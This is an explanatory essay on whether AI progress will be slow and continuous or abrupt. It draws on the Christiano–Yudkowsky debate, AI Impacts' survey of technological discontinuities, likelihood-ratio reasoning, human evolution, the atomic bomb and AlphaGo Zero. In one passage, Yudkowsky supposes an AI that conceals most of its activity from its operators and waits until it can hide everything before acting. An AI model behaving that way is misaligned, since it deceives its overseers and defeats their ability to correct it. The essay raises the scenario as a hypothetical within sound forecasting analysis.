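# What would count as evidence against slow, continuous AI progress

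## The two views and how an observation can count for one of them

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how abrupt it will be. On the slow-takeoff view, AI's abilities and effects grow continuously, so each very powerful system follows a slightly weaker one that had nearly as much effect. On the fast-takeoff view, AI crosses a threshold after which its abilities and effects rise abruptly, with little warning in its earlier effects. The difference matters for preparation because a slow takeoff would let governments and researchers watch the change happen and test their safety methods on weaker systems, while in a fast one the methods available at the time would have to work on the first try.

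Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued the question most fully. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended fast takeoff in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, defended slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and a conversation between the two followed. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is the main record of the dispute. Their views are closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the exchange, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). They looked for near-term events on which their forecasts differed and found hardly any,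 though they eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano starts from an ordinary fact about technology and ends with a large claim about the world:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
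3. So the slightly worse AI is worth paying for. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half that sum, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits.
4. Therefore incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

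(Christiano also restated the conclusion as a forecast about how quickly world output doubles.)

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the slightly worse AI is nearly as useful. Christiano's reason is that the people who build AI are trying to make it useful. In human technology, features that nobody is working on often change abruptly, but a quantity that many people are trying to raise tends to rise gradually, because anyone who spots an easy gain takes it. Alexander gives the example of a company that never set up a sales department. When it finally does, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units, but only a firm oddly indifferent to profit would have waited years to do so.

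AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on the future of AI, gives an economic version of the same idea in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with a human's breadth of ability). Its example is a world where guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one just under. Manufacturers will then spend on the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but what buyers get for each unit of money hardly changes. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well history supports it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know roughly where the threshold lies, which is a lot to assume for AGI, since nobody has built it.

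The reasoning is strongest in a crowded field, where many well-funded teams already compete on the same goal and somebody has taken the easy gains. When Yudkowsky brought up sudden advances in AI, Christiano usually answered that too few people had cared about the task to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected fewer such advances once AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

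### Yudkowsky's reply about precursors

Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse AI will, in some sense, come first. But he calls it "a massively invalid reasoning step" to infer that this AI will be nearly as useful, because a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Another example is chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

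Steady technical progress need not have steady effects. A system that embodies nineteen of twenty crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability, since it may not work until the last insight is in place. Even where ability rises smoothly, the world may respond in steps. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to lie low until it can conceal everything, when it has reason to act. Similarly, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if bureaucracy causes nearly all of the delay. Yudkowsky also compares recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster, to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones but grows without limit if the average is 1.001.

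Yudkowsky presents these scenarios as counterexamples to an inference. In each, the premise about precursors is true but the conclusion about effects is false. He warns readers not to take any single scenario as his forecast. The counterexamples show that Christiano needs a separate argument that precursors are nearly as useful as their successors, but they do not make a jump likely. Yudkowsky's argument that a jump is likely relies on the evolution of human intelligence and his analysis of self-improvement.

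The business examples are also weaker than they look. Amazon's market value measures only one firm, and narrow measures jump more readily than broad ones. AI Impacts, for example, expects miles travelled per dollar to change more abruptly for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more abruptly for all scooters than for all forms of transport. Plenty of companies sold goods at a distance before Amazon. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He says whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology, and he can picture a firm selling superhuman translation for six months before the end. He thinks it would not matter, because everyone would still die.

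Both men allow for profitable precursors, but they differ over how much the precursors do and how long they have to do it. Yudkowsky complains that when Christiano writes that mediocre self-improvement will come "before" great self-improvement, readers assume he means five years before, though nothing in the argument rules out five days. The complaint is fair, because a precursor that arrived five days ahead would technically satisfy the slow-takeoff view but leave nobody time to act.

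### Four claims that often come in one bundle

People who describe AI progress as gradual may be making any of four claims:

- Progress is continuous. No single advance puts AI far above its earlier trend.
- Progress is predictable. Someone who studies the trends can say in advance roughly what AI will be able to do, and when.
- Investment comes before capability. Money and talent flow into AI ahead of the most powerful systems and help to produce them.
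- Transformative AI is far off, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Christiano argues for continuity and early investment, not that transformative AI is far off. "Takeoff speeds" says that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky found this phrasing disingenuous. He replied that the effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Both statements can be true because the shape of a takeoff and its date are separate matters.

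A hypothetical case shows how an observation can count against one of these claims without counting against the others. Suppose AI systems score 50 on a bookkeeping exam one January after gaining ten points a year for several years, so forecasters expect 60 the following January. Instead, the systems gain two points every month and finish the year at 74. This counts against predictability because the forecasts were badly wrong. It doesn't count against continuity, since no month brought a gain of more than two points. It doesn't count against early investment either, since accounting firms had doubled their spending on such systems the year before, which may even explain the speed-up. And a bookkeeping exam provides little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. A commentator who wrote that the result had refuted "gradual progress" would therefore be right only about predictability.

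Progress can be hard to predict even when it follows a smooth curve exactly. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year, with nobody able to measure it directly. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about an improved benchmark score, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Historians who later found the right measure would see the same growth rate in both years. Yudkowsky objects to smooth trend lines largely because nobody knows in advance where on the line the important abilities lie. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast gradual change in the things people care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that if Yudkowsky disliked those measures he should propose another.

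Bundling these claims together also causes trouble in real arguments. In a comment on the forum post *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, which discusses the economist Eli Dourado's doubts about AI's effect on the economy, one reader objected to treating weak economic effects as evidence for a sudden takeoff. The reader argued that weak effects count against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against a slow takeoff without them. This is logically correct, but the economic consequences were the part of Christiano's view that implied there would be a warning. If someone drops them to preserve continuity, the view loses most of its usefulness to the people who have to prepare.

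### Jumps, changes of slope and smooth speed

"Discontinuity" needs a definition that two people can apply to the same graph and get nearly the same answer. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. It measures the size in years, by taking the time the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain and subtracting the time that actually passed.

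size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − (years since the last value)

In the worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts records jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. Noisy or sparse data produce many jumps that are not robust.

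AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the method to 38 technological trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so 12 in 38 is roughly an upper limit on the share of technological trends in general that contain such jumps.

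AI Impacts' method leaves out the moment when a measure first rises from zero, because any first step from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. Yudkowsky is worried about abilities that no earlier machine had, so the method could miss them. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability would also raise some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and the jump would show up there.

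The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been growing hyperbolically, so that the growth rate itself kept rising and the curve approached a vertical line, it was 11 or 13 years ahead. Christiano regards AI as a further, faster step in the hyperbolic growth that the world economy already follows. He and a critic who assumes exponential growth could both calculate correctly and still disagree by centuries about how far ahead of trend a data point was, and therefore about whether it was a jump.

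A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can occur without a one-off jump. For example, around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the average rate across all the records. Similarly, if the invented bookkeeping scores rise by 24 points in a year instead of the usual ten, the systems make 2.4 years of progress and end up 1.4 years ahead of trend. That is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, but it would cause difficulty for anyone planning around the old rate.

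Jumps and changes of slope tend to occur together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. One example is the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. A ceramic compound discovered in 1987 raised the record by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace offers the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in some measure of AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress to follow.

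Some jumps are even predictable. Before 1957 the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes but could not yet reach the other side, so they did not count towards the speed record. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it is already travelling at thousands of knots. When the first intercontinental missile flew, the record jumped by the equivalent of about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The missile was a discontinuity in the speed of transatlantic delivery, but it came out of steady progress in rockets, and Grace points out that anyone following that trend could plausibly have forecast the jump.

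Progress can also be smooth and extremely fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was reviewing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That forecast has no discontinuity, but a parliament that needs two years to pass a law might find little practical difference between it and a sudden jump.

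### What one observation is worth

When two views give different probabilities for the same event, the likelihood ratio determines how much observing that event should change the odds between them. The ratio is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

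Suppose an event has a probability of 10% on the slow-takeoff view and 20% on the fast-takeoff view, and a reader starts with even odds between them. If the event happens, the odds become 20 to 10, or 2 to 1, in favour of fast takeoff, and the reader's probability for fast takeoff rises from 50% to 67%. An observation that doubles the odds in this way is one bit of evidence. If the event does not happen, the odds of fast to slow takeoff become 80 to 90, or 8 to 9, and the probability for fast takeoff falls to 47%. This is about 0.17 of a bit of evidence for slow takeoff.

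Whichever view is true, the event usually doesn't happen, and its absence is slight evidence for slow takeoff. Even if the fast-takeoff probabilities are exactly right, such a question yields an average of only 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.06 of a bit in favour of fast takeoff. It would take about sixteen unrelated questions to expect one full bit. The questions have to be unrelated because three benchmark records that all come from one new training method are closer to one observation than to three.

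Even one bit of evidence can matter. Christiano gives a fast takeoff one chance in three, which is odds of 2 to 1 for a slow one, so a single bit favoring a fast takeoff would bring him to even odds.

An observation favors one view over the other only if the two views gave it different probabilities. If both gave an event one chance in a hundred, it would be surprising but would not be evidence for either. The same goes for an event that both views make nearly certain. Yudkowsky says there will certainly be earlier systems that, in hindsight, foreshadowed any fast takeoff, so the mere existence of a precursor is almost no evidence for Christiano's view. Neither is steady economic growth, because Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. For a precursor to count, someone has to measure how large its effect was compared with its successor's and how many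 months or years earlier it came.

A vague forecast also gains little from a surprise. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. One forecaster gives each answer 10%. Another gives 55% to the answer that continues the trend and 5% to each of the other nine. If one of those nine comes up, the first forecaster gave it twice the probability that the second did, so she gains one bit. If the trend continues, she gave that answer 5.5 times less probability than the second did, so she loses about two and a half bits. Over many such questions, she gains overall only if the trend fails more than about 70% of the time. To gain more than one bit from a particular surprise, she would have had to give it more than 10% beforehand and take that probability away from another answer.

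## Precedents from outside AI: human evolution, the atomic bomb and the aeroplane

Before looking at evidence from AI, a forecaster needs some idea of how often technologies jump, because this strongly affects how much evidence they will need. Someone who believes that one important technology in fifty arrives abruptly starts with odds of 49 to 1 against a jump in AI. They would need about five and a half bits of evidence to reach even odds, while Christiano would need only one bit.

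Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 conversation discussing historical precedents. Christiano suggested that they first reconcile their views of historical technologies and then look for bets. As he saw it, he was predicting that AI would develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky was predicting that it would develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's most important precedent, though, is human evolution.

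### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can have added only a modest number of genes since then. Those genes spread because they helped with tasks like chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Yet the resulting brain can also build a nuclear power plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor practised. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can bring a vast gain in generality, and that AI developers could find a similar change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an older, more cautious statement of the fast-takeoff case, in which the gap between the two species only "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence.

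Christiano answers that chimpanzees are useless at engineering because evolution selected for reproductive success rather than engineering. He argues that usefulness could therefore change abruptly as a by-product, whereas AI companies select for usefulness itself. AI Impacts gives a similar answer, doubting that humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids at what evolution rewarded, namely getting by physically and socially in the short term. It also suggests that humans may owe their success more to sharing innovations through language than to superior individual minds.

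Christiano adds that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the case. Suppose intelligence does improve smoothly with better design, but there is a 50% chance that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, in a way that would produce a sudden burst anyway. The human burst then has a probability of at least 50% on the smooth view and at most 100% on the abrupt view, so the likelihood ratio favouring the abrupt view is at most 2, or one bit. If the explanation had a prior probability of only 10%, the limit would be 10, or 3.3 bits.

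Yudkowsky thinks a theory often deserves a low prior if it relies on explaining away the few contrary data points. He accepts that the path to generality should look somewhat different from evolution's when engineers are aiming for it. But he objects that Christiano has shown only that AI could develop differently from evolution, and has then assumed that it would develop more smoothly.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, splits Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The other is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo put the probability of the first at about 50% and the second at about 30%, because he expects researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while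 untapped potential builds up.

His doubt about the first claim comes partly from a calculation about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes down an average chain of 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten people. At 95%, the chain is twenty people. Because a small gain in accuracy doubles the chain, culture might become useful quite suddenly even under steady evolutionary pressure. A reader objected that this holds for one skill at a time, and that the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually because some are much easier to copy than others. Ngo agreed that the calculation was only suggestive, and the whole exercise moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

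In another version of the analogy, evolution built human minds that gain abilities far faster than evolution can add them, so training may likewise build something inside an AI that improves faster than the training process can improve it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects this inference too.

### Elephants, birds and dinosaurs

The implications of human evolution for AI also depend on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. If the main change was a bigger brain, human intelligence came from enlarging an existing design, much as a laboratory trains a larger version of last year's model. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked Yudkowsky what he would conclude in that case. He said it would be a different world in many ways, one where intelligence was less dangerous by default.

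Christiano thinks human intelligence came mostly from brain size, or the number of neurons. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, do not have general intelligence. Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses (the connections between neurons), and Christiano added that much of an elephant's brain is there to run a large body. Yudkowsky thought this made elephants harder to explain. He argued that an elephant already has room in its skull, and that extra synapses would use a smaller share of its energy than of a hominid's. If more synapses were enough for general intelligence, elephants should have added them, and large dinosaurs should have done so long before. He infers that hominids had better algorithms, which made each additional synapse more useful.

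Christiano used birds to dispute an unstated assumption in this argument. Birds are clever with small brains that use little energy, yet most animals never evolved such brains, so evolution doesn't reliably produce as much intelligence as an animal could support. Had primates not become smart first, just ahead of the birds, he would expect smart elephants within about a hundred million years and smart dinosaurs within several hundred million. He also pointed out that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals. If the decisive change came after humans and chimpanzees separated, it would be a strange coincidence for it to happen in a lineage that was already exceptional.

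Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms improved between dinosaurs and humans, but had not argued the same for chimpanzees and humans. He agreed that his model did not require the later improvement in the same way, although he still expected many changes to brain circuitry in that period. Improvement spread over more than sixty million years is compatible with a gradual view, but the argument from a small design change depends on something important having happened in the last few million.

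But a difference mostly in brain size would not settle the question in Christiano's favour either. If tripling the size of an ape's brain was enough to produce human abilities, adding hardware to an AI might improve it just as dramatically. AI Impacts replies that developers would have noticed such an easy way to improve their systems, and would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time those systems approached human level. The argument then depends, once again, on whether developers make the easy improvements early.

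Yudkowsky said that it would favour his view that humans differ in kind from their ancestors if language models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture to get much further. He also suggested dating the mutations in brain-related genes to find out how much besides brain size was changing. Christiano objected that needing "any" new idea was too low a bar, since language models already needed small fixes as they grew. He would accept that a few differences between humans and their smaller-brained ancestors were as large as the one between transformers (the architecture behind modern language models) and the networks they replaced, if Yudkowsky accepted about ten more such differences further back. Yudkowsky proposed 27 recent differences and 243 earlier ones. Christiano was willing to consider even that, which left them unsure what they disagreed about.

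Christiano had assumed that chimpanzees would be far less intelligent than the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans would predict. When he extended that relationship to chimpanzees, it predicted an intelligence about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of roughly 40. That seemed plausible to him, and he took the size explanation more seriously as a result. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, because most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage and are not scaled-down versions of other people. Christiano also asked for examples from technology of algorithms that had suddenly made an economically important problem something like a hundred times easier. He said that many such cases would change his mind considerably, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

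### The bomb and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's technological examples are machines that did something their precursors had not done even badly. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer of 1903, but none of these was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. No precursor with a tenth of the atomic bomb's force appeared a year before it.

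The jump in explosive power was large. Grace recounts that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength. The atomic bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts (2015) puts that advance at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Christiano replies that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. He estimates that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions at the time, and the project for a couple of per cent of the total. He thinks it is no coincidence that the country outspending everyone else on weapons built the bomb. He also thinks nuclear weapons would have needed a few more years and another few tens of billions to offer significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar, and that even this gain would not have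 been "totally insane". He regards the bomb as the most extreme case that is plausible for AI.

The available figures weakly support him on price. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives when nuclear weapons arrived, but describes its evidence as weak. Yudkowsky had predicted this argument, saying that somebody could surely draw a graph on which the bomb looked like business as usual, especially one that measured destruction against the whole industry's spending. The choice of measure depends on who is asking, since a treasury might care about destruction per dollar while the people of a city would care that one aircraft could now destroy it.

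Another detail of the bomb's history supports Yudkowsky's view. Grace notes that scientists seem to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible only after the weapons were already worth developing on a huge scale. Christiano's argument depends on investors seeing a valuable technology coming and paying for its weaker forms, but here the knowledge came late, and a government then spent a fortune in a few years.

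Christiano says that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that the work of improving it turned flying into an industry. The record of Atlantic crossings supports the first claim. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which ocean liners were averaging by 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. When a modified bomber made the crossing in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liner.

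The first non-stop flight was a jump of 351 years' worth of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, and it followed sixteen years of public improvement in flying machines. As with the first intercontinental missile, anyone tracking the new machines would have had ample warning, but a shipping company plotting only the speeds of liners would have had none. If the same thing happened with AI, both men could point to the record afterwards and feel vindicated.

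### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky suggested that much of the disagreement was about whether AGI will resemble an innovation or a measure of performance across a whole industry. An innovation is one new thing that a small team gets to work for the first time, like the Wright Flyer. An industry's performance, as with computer chips, is the sum of many small improvements, none of which changes it much.

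Christiano accepted the distinction and used it in his argument. He argued that innovations rarely have large effects straight away, because they start small and come to resemble industries as they grow. He described deep learning, the method behind current AI, as "an absolutely stereotypical industry". Early prototypes had brought big surprises, but by 2021 a typical new idea helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

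Yudkowsky replied that big fields are full of strange prototypes, because the thing most worth funding is often not where everyone is competing. The Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of the world's spending on vehicles, and the Chicago reactor a tiny part of its military research. He borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that innovation depends on "secrets", meaning facts that somebody could discover but few people know. On Yudkowsky's reading, slow takeoff requires that no such secret remains about the path to AGI, and he compared this to imagining a world that had vaccine factories standing ready on the first day of the Covid-19 pandemic. (Whether a strange prototype counts as part of a crowded field depends on where one draws the field's boundary.)

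Yudkowsky also said that he expects AGI to be different from everything before it. If it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not be much more worried about it than about them. Christiano did not dispute this but wished it would lead to a prediction that could be checked before the end. Yudkowsky's view also limits what he can infer from history. If AI is that exceptional, the bomb and the Flyer show that jumps are possible but are weak evidence of how probable one is. Christiano's case depends on AI being ordinary, so the frequency of jumps in ordinary technologies matters much more to it.

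### AI Impacts' survey

The fullest attempt to measure that frequency is the survey of 38 trends by AI Impacts, which in 2015 offered a bounty for suggestions. The trends range from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, and these are the ten events behind the large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 100 |
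| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
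| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |

Only some of these jumps changed the world. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, threw shells 25 miles into the air, but they carried a small payload and the gun could aim at nothing smaller than a city. Several celebrated inventions produced no clear jump. For example, American syphilis deaths were already falling quickly before penicillin, and there was no obvious extra drop when it arrived.

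The number of large jumps depended heavily on what was measured. Grace counted 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged two large jumps each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.3. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. This fits Christiano's claim that whatever people most want from a technology improves gradually, although six trends are very few. AI Impacts also found no jumps in three measures of overall value, which took account of costs, but the data were so poor that it could easily have missed some.

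A large, clear jump occurred about once per thousand years of a trend on average, so a single measure would have roughly a 2% chance of one over twenty years. But people who follow AI watch many measures. If they watched fifty unrelated ones, they should expect about one such jump in twenty years even if AI is an ordinary technology, so a single jump somewhere in AI would be weak evidence for fast takeoff. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that looked jumpy. Still, large jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

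AI Impacts starts from a low base rate of jumps and asks whether anything about AGI should raise it. It considers human evolution, feedback from AI that improves AI, the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and several other arguments, and finds none of them compelling. It would raise its estimate if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump in a measure that people were already trying to improve. When it first set out this position, it had verified only around five jumps and called the base rate "extremely low". After the full survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. That should raise the starting probability somewhat, but not close to even odds.

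Christiano's argument depends most on whether jumps become rarer as people put more effort into improving a measure directly, and Grace lists that question among those still to investigate. Only two of the survey's trends came from AI, chess ratings and image-recognition accuracy. Neither contained a jump of even ten years, though the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

### Smooth curves drawn afterwards

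Yudkowsky distrusts evidence of this kind because people who like smooth graphs can always find some. He imagines survivors of a fast takeoff fitting a curve to events that include the last three years and concluding that everything had gone according to trend. Christiano answered that nobody had picked the examples for their smoothness. He and others had looked at every case they could find, and almost nothing resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI.

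The survey is fairly well protected against the charge, since the researchers were looking for jumps and judged each new data point against a line drawn through only the earlier ones. But they still had to choose what to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took about nine days to cross. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, however, the ship was faster. The researchers found a jump of 2,085 years because they measured a message of 140 characters, and they might have found no jump with a long letter.

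Ships provide the clearest example of what Yudkowsky fears. The hyperbolic curve that shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump also removes every jump of more than ten years from the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But the curve was almost immediately useless as a forecast. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, yet about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

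Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about human evolution. He thinks that an observer who believed in smooth progress 20,000 years ago would have seen hominids living on whatever food they could find, with handaxes that could not compare to a wasp's sting, and would have dismissed the idea that they might one day reach the Moon. Christiano thinks the acceleration was already obvious by then, because brains had been growing fast for millions of years and culture for hundreds of thousands. Since both already know the outcome, neither can show what he would have predicted at the time. A fairer test needs a trend published before the surprise, and such a trend existed for the game of Go.

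## Go and protein folding, 2016–2020

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For almost two decades after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, Go programs needed a head start to beat professionals. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Silver (2016) reported that it also won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and that people had thought victory over a professional was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

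Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as a sharp break from the trend. Christiano sees it as several years of extra progress in a game that hardly anyone had spent money on. Unlike most of their examples, this one has ratings that a third party can check.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the move-proposing network to predict what human experts would play, then improved it through self-play. During a match, the search explored the most promising lines and quickly played some of them out to the end to see who won.

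AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the system was given the rules and began by playing random moves. A single network proposed moves and estimated who would win. In each position, a search used this network to look ahead and usually chose better moves than the network had first proposed. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of the game. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

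After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none, using four of Google's specialised AI chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and Google DeepMind (2017) called the program arguably the strongest Go player in history.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The blog post *Truth From Zero* (2017) describes it as a general algorithm that needs only the rules of a two-player strategy game and copious hardware. (In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky sometimes said "AlphaZero" when they meant AlphaGo Zero. The ratings in their argument belong to AlphaGo Zero.)

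AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly from random play to superhuman play over its three-day training run. The climb looks continuous on a chart measured in hours, but on a chart measured in years the whole run is a single point far above the earlier ones.

### The exchange with Hanson

In their 2008 debate, Hanson had argued that no single AI project was likely to pull far ahead of the others. As Yudkowsky understood him, powerful AI would need extensive knowledge of each subject and specialised components from many companies, while a system's overall design, or architecture, would matter much less.

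In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against slow, continuous progress ("foom" is his word for an AI's explosive growth in ability). The program used nothing that humans had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and one laboratory built it without drawing on a market of specialised parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself.

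Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can create unlimited practice for itself. He pointed out that human players also had the complete rules but needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Perhaps the wider world contains facts an AI could not learn so quickly. If Hanson's case now depended on that, Yudkowsky wanted the assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

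Hanson replied that the program was impressive but had little bearing on their disagreement, which was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool that beat humans at a particular job, like the tools computer scientists already had for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that this one was close to being the last one needed. He had responded similarly to earlier Go progress in *How Different AGI Software*, accepting that a small, secretive team sometimes makes a big leap but arguing that most gains come from many small advances.

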